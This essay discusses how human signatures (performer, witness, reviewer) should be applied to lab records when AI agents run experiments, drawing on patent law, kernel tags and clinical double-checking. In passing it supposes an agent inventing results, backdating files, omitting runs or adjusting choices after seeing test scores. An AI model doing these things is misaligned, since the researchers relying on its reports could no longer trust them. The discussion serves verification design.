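Writing "AI agent" in the second line isn't enough, and the Linux kernel project already has rules for what else is needed. Kernel developers end each proposed change with a "Signed-off-by" line giving their name. This certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add the line, because only humans can legally certify the statement. The human who submits the code must review all of the AI-generated part, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility.

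The tool goes on a separate "Assisted-by" line, with the agent's name, the model version and any specialised analysis tools. The example on the page is "Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse", where coccinelle and sparse are programs that search kernel code for faults. Developers leave out ordinary tools such as editors and compilers.

A sign-off in the Linux kernel certifies the right to submit a patch, not authorship of the code. A person can therefore sign honestly for a patch that a model wrote, and naming the model on the next line prevents a false impression about who wrote it. A separate tag, "Reviewed-by", records a claim to have examined someone else's patch. If a laboratory copied the sign-off form under an "authored by" heading, the signer would be claiming to have written the work.

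A later copy of *AI Coding Assistants* no longer has the Assisted-by format and refers readers to separate guidelines for AI-generated content. It keeps the ban on sign-offs and adds instructions for assistants that find and fix bugs. The assistant must try to reproduce the bug, commit its fix without a sign-off, and state plainly what it couldn't build or test. It must never send anything itself. The page explains that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports.

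An experiment needs more than the Assisted-by line, for a simple reason. A reader of a kernel patch has the whole patch and can judge it without knowing how it came about. A reader of an experimental result has a number, and what the number means depends on what the agent did to get it. An adequate description of the performer would include:

- The exact model version, as the provider identifies it, for each model used. A family name such as "Claude" covers many models that behave differently.
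- The software that ran the model as an agent, and what it let the agent touch: which files, which machines, whether it had internet access.
- The instructions word for word, including the standing instruction file and every later message from a person. The agent's summary of its instructions is no substitute.
- Any helper agents, with the part of the work that each one did.

These details partly replace what a reader gets from Ruiz's name. The reader can't ask the agent what it noticed that night, but can give the same version the same instructions and see what it does. This at least tests whether the report is plausible, though the result may differ from run to run. In place of a training file, the reader can look up how that version performs in published tests. But the agent can't be held to the entry, so a person's name has to appear somewhere on the record, beside a claim that person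 can honestly make.

The MHRA's guidance allows for this division. Data should be attributable to the person generating them, but where they come from a machine, the accompanying details can attribute them "to the original data source". It is therefore reasonable to attribute a result to an agent, but it would be a mistake to treat that attribution as a signature.

### What mathematicians have started to write

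Some of the most candid authorship statements of late 2026 come from theoretical computer science, where models now find many of the proofs. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. For decades, nobody knew whether a computer could always find one in time proportional to the size of the network without making random choices. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their part was to verify, simplify and clarify the work.

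In their published statement, the three authors say who had the ideas and claim only what they did themselves. The sentence "we used AI tools in preparing this paper" would also have been true, but a reader would have drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

Other papers from the same month divide the work more finely. *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026) reports that the author had a proof for one special kind of network, the complete graph, before using AI, and that GPT-6 Astra was given this proof and produced one for networks in general. Another result started from a conversation with a colleague, Paweł Gawrychowski, and the author asked the model to try the idea. *Pairwise Reconnection for Cost-Distance Steiner Trees* (2026) credits ChatGPT 5.6 Sol with suggesting a different formulation and names the parts of the argument that the author developed. *Flows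 in High Degree Places* (2026) attributes the first algorithm and a hardness result to Claude Opus 5.5, and the simplification and the manuscript to the human authors.

The sequence in the minimum-cut paper is the best pattern for a laboratory record because it describes the state of things before the agent started. "I specified it" is a claim about that earlier state, and someone could check it against a dated file.

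A researcher can't simply reuse these statements for an experiment, however. None of the four disclosures gives the full prompts, but this hardly matters because a competent reader can check a proof on the page, whoever found it. When Khanna, Putterman and Song say that they verified the proof, the proof is there in the paper. A researcher who said the same about an agent's experiment would be claiming to have verified events that the report only describes, and reading the report carefully wouldn't be enough. She would need the logs, the code as it ran and a list of all the runs, including those the agent left out.

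### Authors of papers, and the professor who never enters the laboratory

For publication, many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which sets four conditions for authorship. An author must have contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data; drafted the paper or revised it critically; approved the final version; and agreed to be accountable for the work. The committee excludes AI tools from authorship because they can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of what they produce.

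A person can be an author in either sense without being one in the other. Ruiz performed her test and must sign for it, but she wouldn't be an author of a paper that used the result if she had no hand in the paper. A professor who designed the study and revised the draft may well be an author of the paper without having performed anything that she could sign for under 211.194(a)(7). An agent can fail the ICMJE's test for authorship and still have performed every run, so leaving it off the byline is no reason to leave it out of the laboratory record.

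Many scientists will object that directing has always counted as doing in a laboratory run by a principal investigator, the senior scientist who raises the money and sets the questions. She may not have held a pipette in ten years, but her papers still say "we measured", and nobody accuses her of lying. If she can say that about a doctoral student's work, they will ask, why can't she say it about an agent's?

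Stoyanov and Ilieva supply a formal version of the thought. They describe a lead researcher who assigns work to a team of people, and then replace some or all of the team with language models. For any scientific claim $g$, they write $O(g)$ for how much of the work machines carried out, from 0 for none to 1 for all. $V(g)$ is 1 if people have completed the necessary verification, $R(g)$ is the set of people who take responsibility, and $P(g)$ is 1 if someone presents the claim as scientifically warranted. Their condition for presenting a claim responsibly is

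$$P(g) = 1 \implies V(g) = 1 \text{ and } R(g) \neq \varnothing,$$

whatever the value of $O(g)$. Swapping students for agents changes $O$ and leaves the researcher's duties as they were.

This seems right as far as it goes, and it supports "I directed it". A researcher who would have been entitled to the word with a student is entitled to it with an agent, if she did the same directing. But $O$ and $R$ are separate quantities in this framework. A researcher can be in $R(g)$, fully responsible for the claim, while $O(g)$ is 1 and the machine carried out everything. To go from "I answer for it" to "I did it" is to confuse the two. (A single number for $O$ is also too coarse for a laboratory record, which has to show which steps the agent carried out.)

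The custom of writing "we measured" applies only to papers, so it is narrower than the objection suggests. In the same laboratory, the notebook page has the student's name on it, and a professor who crossed that out and put her own would be doing what FDA called falsification. The "we" in the paper is also true, because the student who did the measuring is normally one of the authors, or at least appears in the acknowledgements. If an agent did the measuring and the journal doesn't allow agents as authors, nobody in the "we" measured anything, though a disclosure elsewhere in the paper can correct this.

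The professor could also ask the student who did the work. He could tell her that the second batch had looked cloudy, or refuse to sign for a measurement he hadn't made. Much of the trust in the word "directed" came from the presence of such a person, who signed under his own name. A researcher who directs an agent has to get the same assurance from the run records. If those are missing, she may still have directed the experiment, but she can't say much about what happened in it.

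## Signing as witness: seeing the work and understanding the page

Haddad's entry for her overnight runs relies on her word about the specification and on records of what the agent did. A reader who doubts her word has nobody else to ask. Laboratories dealt with this problem long before AI agents existed by having someone who took no part in the work also sign the page. That person may have watched the work or only read about it afterwards, and American patent lawyers argued for much of the twentieth century about how much such a signature proved.

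### Why notebooks had a second signature

Under the old US patent law, if two people claimed the same invention, the patent went to whoever had invented it first, even if the other had applied first. The Patent Office settled these disputes in a proceeding called an interference. The later applicant usually had to show that he had "reduced the invention to practice" before his rival's filing date, meaning that he had made the thing or carried out the process and established that it would work for its purpose. Having the idea, which lawyers call conception, was enough only if he had also worked on it diligently from just before the rival filed.

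The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals heard appeals from the Patent Office until the Federal Circuit replaced it in 1982. In *Allen v. Blaisdell et al* (1952), it treated as elementary the rule that a claimant could not win on his own testimony alone, "no matter how honest and truthful he may be". Records the inventor wrote at the time didn't help much either. In *Senkus v. Johnston* (1948), the court accepted the inventor's notebook entries and reports as evidence that he had had the idea, but called the same documents "merely self-serving" on whether he had made it work.

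The rule was meant to prevent fraud, as a Patent Office panel explained in 1959 in a passage that the Board of Patent Appeals and Interferences quoted in *Hahn et al. v. Wong* (1989). The panel reasoned that scientists take each other's reports on faith and correct them later if necessary, but a tribunal can't, because unscrupulous people with much to gain would invent records. A tribunal therefore wants a witness under oath who has "too little to gain and too much to lose by perjury". The panel admitted that this was awkward for honest researchers and suggested that they share their laboratories with somebody, as some companies already required.

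A less demanding custom was to have a colleague read the notebook. The scientist wrote in a bound book with numbered pages, and every so often the colleague read the new pages, then signed and dated them under a formula such as "read and understood". The colleague couldn't be an inventor, since a co-inventor has the same reasons to lie, and had to be able to follow the science. In a 1976 case, Grasselli v. Dewing, the CCPA was willing to count a dated signature as evidence if the witness knew the field well enough to understand the page, especially if the page came from an organised research programme.

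The United States changed the rule for applications filed from 16 March 2013. Priority now goes to the first inventor to file, so the date of an experiment rarely decides who gets a patent, and the notebook witness has lost most of the job. Some of it remains:

- Disputes over older applications still follow the old law. The Federal Circuit decided one in January 2023 about a prototype from 2007.
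- Someone who attacks a patent in court by testifying, say, that he sold the same device years earlier needs corroboration too. Hird's *In Finnigan's Wake*, a law review article, deals with the 1999 Federal Circuit decision that extended the requirement to all testimony offered to invalidate a patent, a change it calls confusing. It opens with an imaginary arson trial that depends on a single credible eyewitness. A criminal jury may convict on such testimony, but the same eyewitness, alone, could not defeat a patent.
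- Under the new law, an applicant can allege that an earlier filer took the invention from him. He needs corroboration that he had communicated it to the filer.

In all of these, the supporting evidence has to come from a source other than the person making the claim. Kim, Rodkey and Ferrill (2018) drew that lesson from Apator v. Kamstrup, a Federal Circuit case of the same year, in *Corroborating Evidence of Conception Must Be Independent of Inventor Testimony*. A document doesn't corroborate the inventor's account if it is meaningful only with the inventor's explanation.

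### Two signatures at Dow

Stephen Hahn, a chemist at Dow Chemical, and a co-inventor applied for a patent on a new polymer on 9 June 1986. Pui Wong, whose patent belonged to Shell, had filed for the same compound on 23 December 1985. To start an interference, Hahn had to show in writing that he would win if Wong relied only on his filing date.

Hahn swore that he had made the polymer before Wong filed. He attached the notebook pages and plots from five kinds of chemical analysis, and two colleagues supplied affidavits. William Harris, a senior research chemist, stated that he had read and understood page 41 of one notebook. David Hughes, a project leader who worked on polymer synthesis himself, stated that he had read and understood pages 6 to 32 of that notebook and pages 5 to 52 of another, and had signed at pages 32 and 52.

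This was good witnessing by the standards of the custom. The stamped signature block covered more than "read and understood". The signer confirmed that he had read the entries and understood the subject matter, that the pages had no unfilled or uncancelled spaces, and that the handwriting was Stephen Hahn's. The stamp was dated 10 October 1984, more than fourteen months before Wong's application.

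Hahn lost before an enlarged panel of seven, with two dissenting. The majority reasoned that Hughes and Harris "merely establish the existence of the particular pages". Neither explained how he could have known that Hahn had done the work described, and as far as anyone could tell, they knew of it only from what Hahn had written. The majority also wouldn't rely on the stamped date, because someone has to testify that a date on an exhibit is right, and neither man had sworn to the day he read the pages.

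In *Hahn v. Wong*, 892 F.2d 1028 (1989), the Federal Circuit affirmed the decision and described two kinds of evidence that would have been enough. These were testimony from a witness, other than an inventor, who saw the invention made and working, and evidence of surrounding facts that doesn't depend on information from the inventor. The two signatures supplied neither, and "did not independently corroborate the statements made on those pages".

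The plots were Hahn's best argument. An infrared spectrum is close to a fingerprint for a compound, and the two dissenters thought it virtually impossible to produce one without having the compound. The court replied that somebody other than Hahn had to interpret the graphs and connect them with the polymer in dispute, and neither colleague had done so. The misattributed numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced in agents' papers had much the same fault, because they were not correctly connected to what they were said to describe.

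A notebook page is much more convincing when it fits into a routine that other people can describe. In an earlier case, *Berges v. Gottstein* (1980), a chemist won with notebooks, spectra and the testimony of other members of his research team, who swore to the laboratory's routine for identifying, storing and testing new compounds and traced the compound at issue through it. An organised programme also counted in the winner's favour in *Lacotte v. Thomas* (1985), where the losing side complained that everything rested on one notebook page with a handwritten date.

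Hahn may still have made the polymer in 1984. His lawyers offered further evidence after the first ruling, but the Board refused to consider it. The lawyers said they had left it out because they hadn't understood what kind of corroboration the law required, and the rules don't accept that excuse. The rules had also become stricter in 1984, and the dissenters would have let the case go forward on the dated stamp, the spectra and Dow's reputation as an organised employer. The Board's majority and the court agreed, though, on what the two signatures proved by themselves.

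### What other witnesses could say

Hughes understood the work but hadn't seen it. Other inventors produced witnesses with a different mixture of the two.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Mathieson Alkali Works, Inc. v. Crowley* (1943), the inventor George Cunningham needed to show that his chemical process for making sulphides had worked by 15 June 1935, when an Italian rival filed. His witness was his superior, Maurice Taylor, who had talked to him and read his notebooks and reports but never saw the process run. Both the Patent Office and the trial court accepted the notebooks as proof of the idea but not of a working process. The entries supported this view, since Cunningham had described his experiments as showing a possibility that deserved more study. Taylor was also a poor witness to what the notebooks meant, admitting in a report that August that he was "a little vague" about what exactly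 Cunningham had done.

The same court warned the Patent Office against accepting only eyewitness corroboration, since circumstantial evidence can corroborate even in criminal trials. How much corroboration an inventor needs depends on how strong his own evidence is. Cunningham's was weak, partly because he had testified by deposition and nobody had cross-examined him.

In the CCPA's *Gortatowsky v. Anwar* (1971), the witness was in the room. The Coca-Cola Company held the licence to Claude Gortatowsky's patent application, and PepsiCo owned the competing one. Both concerned a soft-drink emulsion in which only caramel, normally a colouring, kept the oil mixed with the water. Gortatowsky said that he had made five such emulsions in August and October 1963, and three people said in affidavits that his assistant, Leroy Tatum, always helped him in the laboratory.

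Tatum fetched supplies and ran errands. He knew that Gortatowsky was working with caramel and corn oil because he had brought them, but he could not say whether caramel was the only thing added to the oil, which was the whole invention. The court held that being present isn't enough unless the witness can testify to the work. The notebook was not sufficient evidence either. Nobody had read or witnessed it, Gortatowsky kept it in date order only "to a degree", and he sometimes left blanks to fill in later. The judges weren't satisfied that it had existed and been properly kept at the time he claimed.

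Agilent, an instrument maker, did better in the Federal Circuit's *Dionex Softron GmbH v. Agilent Technologies, Inc.* (2023). The invention was a way of pressurizing a liquid sample before it enters a chromatograph, an instrument that separates mixtures by pumping them through a column. Agilent's inventor, Wolfgang Kretz, testified that he had a working prototype by 1 June 2007, six months before the earliest date that Dionex claimed. Agilent had no laboratory notebooks, photographs or development reports to support his testimony, but it did have two people who had worked near him.

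Martin Bäuerle testified that he had seen the prototype work. Dionex objected that he didn't know its hydraulic layout and had learned about the pressure step from documents Kretz had produced. The court answered that a witness needn't know every detail or be an "over-the-shoulder observer". Bäuerle had understood enough to recognise that the prototype did everything in the claim. The other colleague, Manfred Berndt, could say little more than that people considered the prototype a success, but the Board was free to give that some weight too. Agilent won, although nobody had read and signed a page.

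| Witness | Saw the work | Understood it | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes | No | Yes, from the notebook | No |
| Taylor | No | Only vaguely | No |
| Tatum | Was in the room | Not the point that mattered | No |
| Bäuerle | Yes | Enough to recognise the invention | Yes, with the other evidence |

A witness to the act therefore claims both to have been there and to have understood enough of what they saw to say what it was. Tatum could honestly have claimed only to have been there. A witness to the page can truthfully sign a page describing an experiment that nobody did, and would have no way of knowing that it never took place.

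The cases are about inventors with patents at stake, and an ordinary research record doesn't have to meet their standard. They are still useful because opposing lawyers had every reason to find out how much each signature proved.

### How often a second signature means a second look

All four of those witnesses were probably telling the truth. But routine work often requires a second signature many times a shift, and the signer may then have done nothing except sign. The best evidence on this comes from hospitals and fertility clinics.

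Between April and September 2016, trained observers watched 298 nurses on nine wards of a Sydney children's hospital give 5,140 doses of medicine to 1,523 children, and recorded what the nurses did. For most medicines, hospital policy required a second nurse to check the order, the calculation and the prepared dose independently, without being told the first nurse's answer. A reviewer who didn't know whether anyone had checked a dose then compared it with the child's chart to find errors.

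The policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses did an independent check for 36 of them (1 per cent). For 3,296 (92.5 per cent), they did a "primed" check, in which the first nurse shared information, such as the name of the drug, that could lead the second to see what she expected. They did an incomplete check, or none, for the other 231. The error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. These high rates include every departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except those in timing.

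There were far too few independent checks to tell whether they work. But compliance was over 90 per cent when measured by whether a second nurse took part and 1 per cent when measured by whether she did what the policy described, and two sets of initials on a chart would not show which kind of check had been done.

Where a double-check was optional, nurses chose to do one for 416 of 1,577 doses. The error rate was 29 per 100 for these doses and 37 per 100 for the rest. Nearly all of these checks were also primed. Nurses with under two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check, perhaps because they were unsure. If so, a signature that someone sought may be worth more than one that the form always requires. This is a guess from an observational study, and other differences between the doses could explain part of the gap.

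Even a real second check misses many errors. In an earlier simulation, researchers planted errors and had 43 pairs of nurses either double-check or single-check. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs caught them, compared with two of the 22 single-checking pairs.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observation and interviews in children's units, shows how the habit forms. Two registered nurses had to sign for each medicine, and the primed check developed as a way to meet that requirement when staff or time was short. The researchers called it "performative at best". One nurse explained that the dose hadn't changed in three shifts, so there was no reason to repeat the whole process. A 2026 systematic review, *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, recommends that future studies distinguish an independent check from a double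 signature, because few existing studies have.

The nurse who skips the check knows that she has skipped it. *Involuntary automaticity*, following an argument by Brian Toft and Hugh Mascie-Taylor, describes a harder case. Someone who repeats the same check many times can start doing it without attention and not notice. They then firmly but mistakenly believe that everything is in order. Asking such a person to be honest won't help, because they already sign sincerely.

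In 2002 the British government's chief medical officer commissioned Toft to investigate four fertility clinic incidents at hospitals in Leeds. Toft (2004), in *Independent review of the circumstances surrounding four adverse events*, reports that in one, a white couple had mixed-race twins after somebody used the wrong sperm. He couldn't establish where in the process the mistake happened. In another, the informal double-check had lapsed that day because the embryologist was short of colleagues and had a heavy workload. A member of staff who later became free did the check and discovered that the wrong sperm had been used, in time to stop anyone using the embryos.

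Britain then made double witnessing compulsory for every laboratory procedure, according to The Independent's *Scores of fertility clinics may risk patient safety*, but the rule didn't guarantee that people followed it. The same article reports that inspectors repeatedly found failings in double witnessing at the unit run by Guy's and St Thomas' in London, where one embryologist realised she had fertilised a patient's eggs with a sample from the wrong man.

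Many IVF clinics now use electronic witnessing, in which each dish carries a radio tag and an alarm sounds if dishes from two patients are on the same workstation. Thornhill, Orriols Brunetti and Bird (2013), in *Measuring human error in the IVF laboratory using an electronic witnessing system*, counted 23 true mismatches in 21,523 witnessed steps at a London clinic, about one in a thousand, and staff corrected each within ten seconds. Forbrig, Peirce and colleagues (2025), in a study from the clinic Fertility North, found 138 mismatches in 73,719 steps (0.19 per cent). Sixteen involved biological material, and these were most frequent after four in the afternoon. The overall mismatch rate differed between operators.

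These are counts of slips that a machine caught, so we can't tell from them how many a second embryologist would have caught, or how often one would have initialled the sheet anyway. The company that sells the London system also distributes the paper. Thornhill and colleagues list the usual ways in which manual checking fails: people skip the check, do only part of it, do it without thinking, or do it at some other time. Checking at another time produces a false record even if the check was careful, because anyone who signs as a witness claims to have been there when the act happened.

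### Watching an agent that works overnight

Suppose Haddad asks a colleague to witness her agent's fourteen runs, and he stays all night to watch. He would see the agent's messages, the commands it issued and lines of training log scrolling past, several runs at a time, from machines in another building. He would not see the computation itself, and software could have saved all the text on his screen.

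A person who stands next to Ruiz during the tablet test sees which tablets go into the flask, a fact that no file contains unless somebody types it in. An embryologist who watches a colleague move an embryo sees which dish it came from. These witnesses connect the record to physical things. In a machine learning run, by contrast, most of the things involved are already files, so a person watching adds little to a good run record, and people get tired. A colleague who was merely logged in to the same chat channel that night is in Tatum's position.

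Some parts of an experiment happen outside the files. People may have labelled the data by hand, unplugged a machine from the network, or told the agent something over a voice link that nobody transcribed. Someone who was present can usefully sign as a witness to these events.

For the rest, it makes more sense to choose which steps to witness, as fertility clinics do. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's guidance, *Witnessing and protocol deviations in the in vitro fertilization and andrology laboratory* (2026), lists the steps that need a witness, essentially whenever a sample changes containers. Witnessing has to happen in real time, before the sample moves, so that it can prevent a mistake. The witness should know the laboratory and understand why the step matters. When staff discard embryos, the operator reads the patient's two identifiers aloud, and the witness looks at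 them too and repeats them.

An agent-run experiment has a few steps where a mistake is hard to undo. One is the first evaluation on test data that nobody has yet used for tuning, because after that the agent has the score and can adjust its choices to it. A colleague could spend five minutes with Haddad before she releases the test data, read out the code version and data hash on the launch screen, and compare them with the specification. He could then sign as a witness, attesting only to what he saw himself: "Present when run 14 started, 10 November, 06:40. Code version and data hash matched the specification."

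He could also do what Bäuerle did and see the thing work. Haddad would rerun the winning setup from the stored code with a new random seed while he watched it reach about the reported score. That is probably worth more than a night in front of the logs. He would be a witness only to the rerun, though, so his signature should carry that day's date. His signature wouldn't show how many other setups the agent tried before it found this one.

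ASRM allows an electronic system to replace the second person as witness for some procedures, so that an embryologist can work alone. The clinic has to validate the system, train people on it and keep auditing it. A person must still witness a few critical steps, including mixing eggs and sperm and confirming identity before an embryo goes into a patient. ASRM also worries that staff will pay less attention once they trust the machine. The FDA's rule for automated equipment likewise still requires a person to do the check.

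The control program in Wong's study, which kept its own ledger of every trial, is a fair counterpart to the radio tags. A second AI agent that watches the first is a weaker substitute. It may well raise useful alarms, but its record is another machine-written account, and the agent can't testify or lose anything by being wrong. A laboratory can list such a monitor by name and version as a source of evidence, but shouldn't put it on the witness line.

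### What a timestamp proves better than a colleague

The Board thought Hughes's signature established only that the pages existed. Software can now establish that a computer file exists far more reliably than a witness's signature can.

To create a trusted timestamp, a program first computes a hash of the files. Then an outside service, which neither the researcher nor the agent controls, adds the current time to the hash and cryptographically signs the pair. Anyone can later recompute the hash and confirm that exactly these files existed by that time. The outside service is essential. Git also dates every commit, but it takes the date from the computer's clock or a value the user sets, so an agent could backdate its work as easily as a person could.

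Hughes's stamp contained several separate claims, and they don't all fare alike:

| Claim in the stamp | What establishes it for an agent's files | What a person still adds |
|---|---|---|
| These pages existed on this date | A hash with an outside timestamp | Nothing |
| No blanks that someone could fill later | The same hash | Nothing |
| The entries are in Hahn's handwriting | Login records, and the model version in the run record | Who was using the account, if person and agent share it |
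| I read the pages | An access log, which shows only that somebody opened them | The signer's word |
| I understand them | Nothing automatic | All of it |

Timestamps would have removed several difficulties in the patent cases. With them, nobody could have suspected Gortatowsky of filling in his blanks afterwards. Agilent relied on a document with a creation date in 2006 and a last change in November 2008, so it needed Bäuerle to testify that the document had shown the prototype's layout in 2007. A timestamped copy from 2007 would have settled what the document contained then.

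Hughes's signature wouldn't have shown that the prototype worked, and a hash has the same limitation. If an agent invents a result at 03:12 and the system timestamps the report at 03:13, the timestamp proves only that the invented result existed at 03:13. A timestamp also gives only the latest time at which a record could have been written. To confirm that Haddad wrote her specification before the first run, a reader needs the timestamp on the specification and a start time for the run from a source that the agent couldn't edit.

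Stronger evidence comes from records that nobody wrote in order to be believed, such as the cluster's job list, the storage system's access log and the bill for computing time. These resemble what the Federal Circuit called surrounding facts. If the agent reports fourteen runs and the scheduler lists fourteen jobs of plausible length, under the right code version, the list independently supports the report. The agent's report alone is like Hahn's notebook, however many people have signed it, and so is any log that the agent could have written. Courts have not had to rule on whether a scheduler's log corroborates an AI agent, and the comparison is only an analogy. But the test, whether the evidence depends on information from the person or machine that made the claim, carries over without much trouble.

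### What is left for "understood"

Once the date and integrity of the page are established, all a witness to the page can add is that they understood it, and people have always been most casual about that part. Hughes put one signature to 27 pages. An agent may produce forty experiments and a fluent report in a night, and a reader can easily mistake the report's fluency for their own understanding.

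STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted an experimental rule for 2027 requiring each submission to include a video of an author explaining the work. Its committee was concerned that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. A laboratory could use a similar test for anyone who signs "understood". A signer has a good basis for the signature if she can explain, with the agent's session closed, what the experiment compared, what it held fixed and which result would have counted against the idea. If she has to open the agent's summary to answer, she has read it but shouldn't yet sign that she understood it.

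A video is an imperfect test because somebody can rehearse an explanation that a model wrote, and the viewer can't interrupt. Answering a colleague's questions for ten minutes would be harder to fake, and in a small laboratory it is also less trouble than recording a video.

A signer who passes such a test may still have understood every setting of a training run that never took place. Hughes was a polymer chemist, and nobody suggested that he hadn't understood Hahn's pages.

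Haddad did none of the runs, so she can honestly sign as having "read and understood" in a way that somebody who had done them could not. Her signature is poor corroboration, though, because she wants the result to be right and what she knows about the night comes from the agent. If she asked the agent to explain the difficult parts, her understanding comes from it as well. She can still truthfully say that she understood, but her signature gives a sceptic no new evidence. A colleague with no stake in the result is a better witness, as the patent custom required, and he should date his signature with the day he read the report, however long after the runs.

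A witness doesn't have to understand the whole page. An operator in a drug factory initials the steps she did, and a witness can likewise record which parts he understood: "Read in full, 12 November. Understood, except the derivation of the learning-rate rule." This is more believable than a blanket statement, and it shows the next reader which parts nobody has looked at closely.

Better still, he can write down what he understood. Hahn's graphs failed partly because nobody except Hahn had explained what they showed. Hughes was well qualified to explain them, but he only signed under a standard form of words. A witness to an agent's report could write, "The baseline in the main table is the untuned optimiser. The improvement is an average over five seeds, from runs 9 to 13." If he takes that from the report, it records how a competent reader understood the claim on that date, which matters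 when people later disagree about what "baseline" meant. If he checks the logs to find out whether it is true, he is reviewing the work and should sign as a reviewer.

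## Signing as reviewer: what was examined, against what, and how much of it

21 CFR 211.194 has the most exact wording in drug regulation for a reviewer's signature, and it also requires whoever performs a test to sign for it. Paragraph (a)(8), in FindLaw's copy, requires the initials or signature of "a second person" to show that the original records have been reviewed "for accuracy, completeness, and compliance with established standards".

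In the tablet test, Osei is the second person. For accuracy, he compares Ruiz's entries with the balance printout and the instrument's graphs, and checks her calculations. For compliance, he needs the written method and the limits. Completeness is harder to check because he has to notice what is missing. If the instrument's own list shows seven measurements and Ruiz's record has six, Osei shouldn't sign until somebody has explained the seventh. Spectroscopy's *How Complete Are Your Data?*, a column on laboratory quality, calls 211.194(a) the worst area of compliance in regulated laboratories.

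The words "original records" rule out reviewing only an agent's report. "A second person" is also a poor fit for agent-run work, because it assumes that a first person did the work and looked at the result. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe work without that first person in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. They gave groups of agents a scientific field and told them to make progress, and within weeks they had more notes, proofs and draft papers than they could review in months. They argue that publishing relies on an author having already checked the work, and that later reviews cannot replace that check if nobody did it. The reviewer of an agent's experiment may be the first person to examine it, and should find out whether this is the case before deciding how much to read.

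Haddad could review her agent's fourteen runs herself, since she didn't perform them. But she would be comparing them with a specification she wrote, and a mistake in it would look right to her, so a colleague has a better chance of noticing it.

### Ten reviewers with no stated duties

In Pharmaceutical Technology's *Signatures* (2019), the consultant Siegfried Schmitt answers a drug company whose auditor had asked what the signatures on its controlled documents meant. The company replied that each signer was an author, a reviewer or an approver, and thought that was clear. The auditor pointed out that some documents listed the names and titles of up to ten reviewers but didn't describe what each was supposed to review.

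Schmitt's example is a procedure for cleaning manufacturing equipment. He would expect the operators to check that a person can carry out the instructions, and the validation team to compare the instructions with the cleaning methods it has already tested. Regulatory affairs would check the manufacturing licence. The health and safety officer would look for precautions wherever the procedure uses a flammable or corrosive solvent. A company can write these duties into a general procedure or state each one beside the relevant signature. Schmitt finishes by asking whether the company needs ten reviewers.

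If their duties aren't stated, all ten signers can sign honestly and still leave the solvent unexamined, because the operators and the safety officer each thought the other had dealt with it. More signatures may make this more likely, since each reviewer has more colleagues to rely on. If the record states what each signer was responsible for checking, a reader can see that nobody covered the solvent. For a small machine learning group, it is probably better to write these duties beside the signatures than in a procedure, because people copy and forward run records without the procedures that explain them.

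### What a kernel reviewer states

Linux kernel developers used the "Reviewed-by" line before they had agreed what it meant. Corbet (2007), in *RFC*, a message to the kernel's mailing list, noted that the tag had already appeared on some patches although nobody had yet discussed its meaning, and put forward a "reviewer's statement of oversight" for comment. Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* contains the statement that developers adopted. Anyone who adds the tag states four things:

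- They have carried out a technical review of the patch to judge whether it is ready for the kernel.
- They have told the submitter about any problems or questions, and the answers satisfied them.
- They believe that the patch is worthwhile and free of known issues that would argue against including it.
- They think it sound, but don't "make any warranties or guarantees that it will achieve its stated purpose".

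The last point matters most to a nervous signer, because a reviewer can be honest, competent and wrong. *To Err Is Human* (2025) gives an idea of how often. An AI checker examined 2,500 published machine learning papers, all from peer-reviewed venues, and found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, over half of them in mathematics or formulas. The disclaimer doesn't protect a reviewer who never looked, because the first statement would be false, or one who knew of a serious problem and kept quiet.

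The kernel has separate tags for weaker or different claims. "Tested-by" means the named person ran the patch successfully in some environment. "Acked-by" means someone, often the maintainer of the affected code, has at least looked at the patch and accepts it, or perhaps only the part that concerns them. According to the documentation, people who merge patches sometimes turn a casual "yep, looks good to me" into an Acked-by, but it is better to ask for an explicit one.

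The drug rule lists the criteria for a review, and the kernel statement adds what the reviewer did about problems and what they don't promise. Neither requires the reviewer to state how much they read. A reader can assume the reviewer read all of a forty-line patch, but not all of an agent's project with hundreds of runs.

### What there is to review in an agent's experiment

"Reviewed by" could refer to any of five different examinations, and a reviewer who has done one of them has not necessarily done the others.

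| What the reviewer examines | Compared with | Can catch | Will miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The question the researcher wants to answer | A comparison that could never answer it | Anything the agent did later |
| Code | The specification | A program that computes the wrong thing | Runs that used another version or other settings |
| Run records | The scheduler's job list and the specification | Missing runs, changed settings | A fault in the code that all the runs share |
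| Agent's report | The run records | Invented numbers, and real ones from the wrong run | Correct numbers from a bad test |
| Conclusion | All the results, including the unwelcome ones | Claims that the results don't support | False results that look plausible |

Much of a reviewer's later work depends on how explicit the specification is. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers examined short programs, each with one planted bug. Some of the bugs were wrong only by the customs of a trade, such as an insurance calculation that divided by 365 days where insurers use the actual number of days. Across the experiments with such bugs, detection ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on how visible the custom was in the code and which model reviewed it. Each experiment had only five programs, so the percentages are rough. A human reviewer who didn't know the custom would have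 the same difficulty. Similarly, if the specification doesn't fix the number of evaluation samples, a reviewer can't tell that the agent has changed it.

The dangerous faults in code don't cause crashes. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that found several such faults in statistical analyses that human reviewers had already been through. In one, a program meant to score a model against real data was running on simulated data, so the benchmark figure in the paper was meaningless. People who review papers rarely look at the code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI and human reviews of papers from the Nature journals, and one remarked that a human "would not open up the raw code to find this out".

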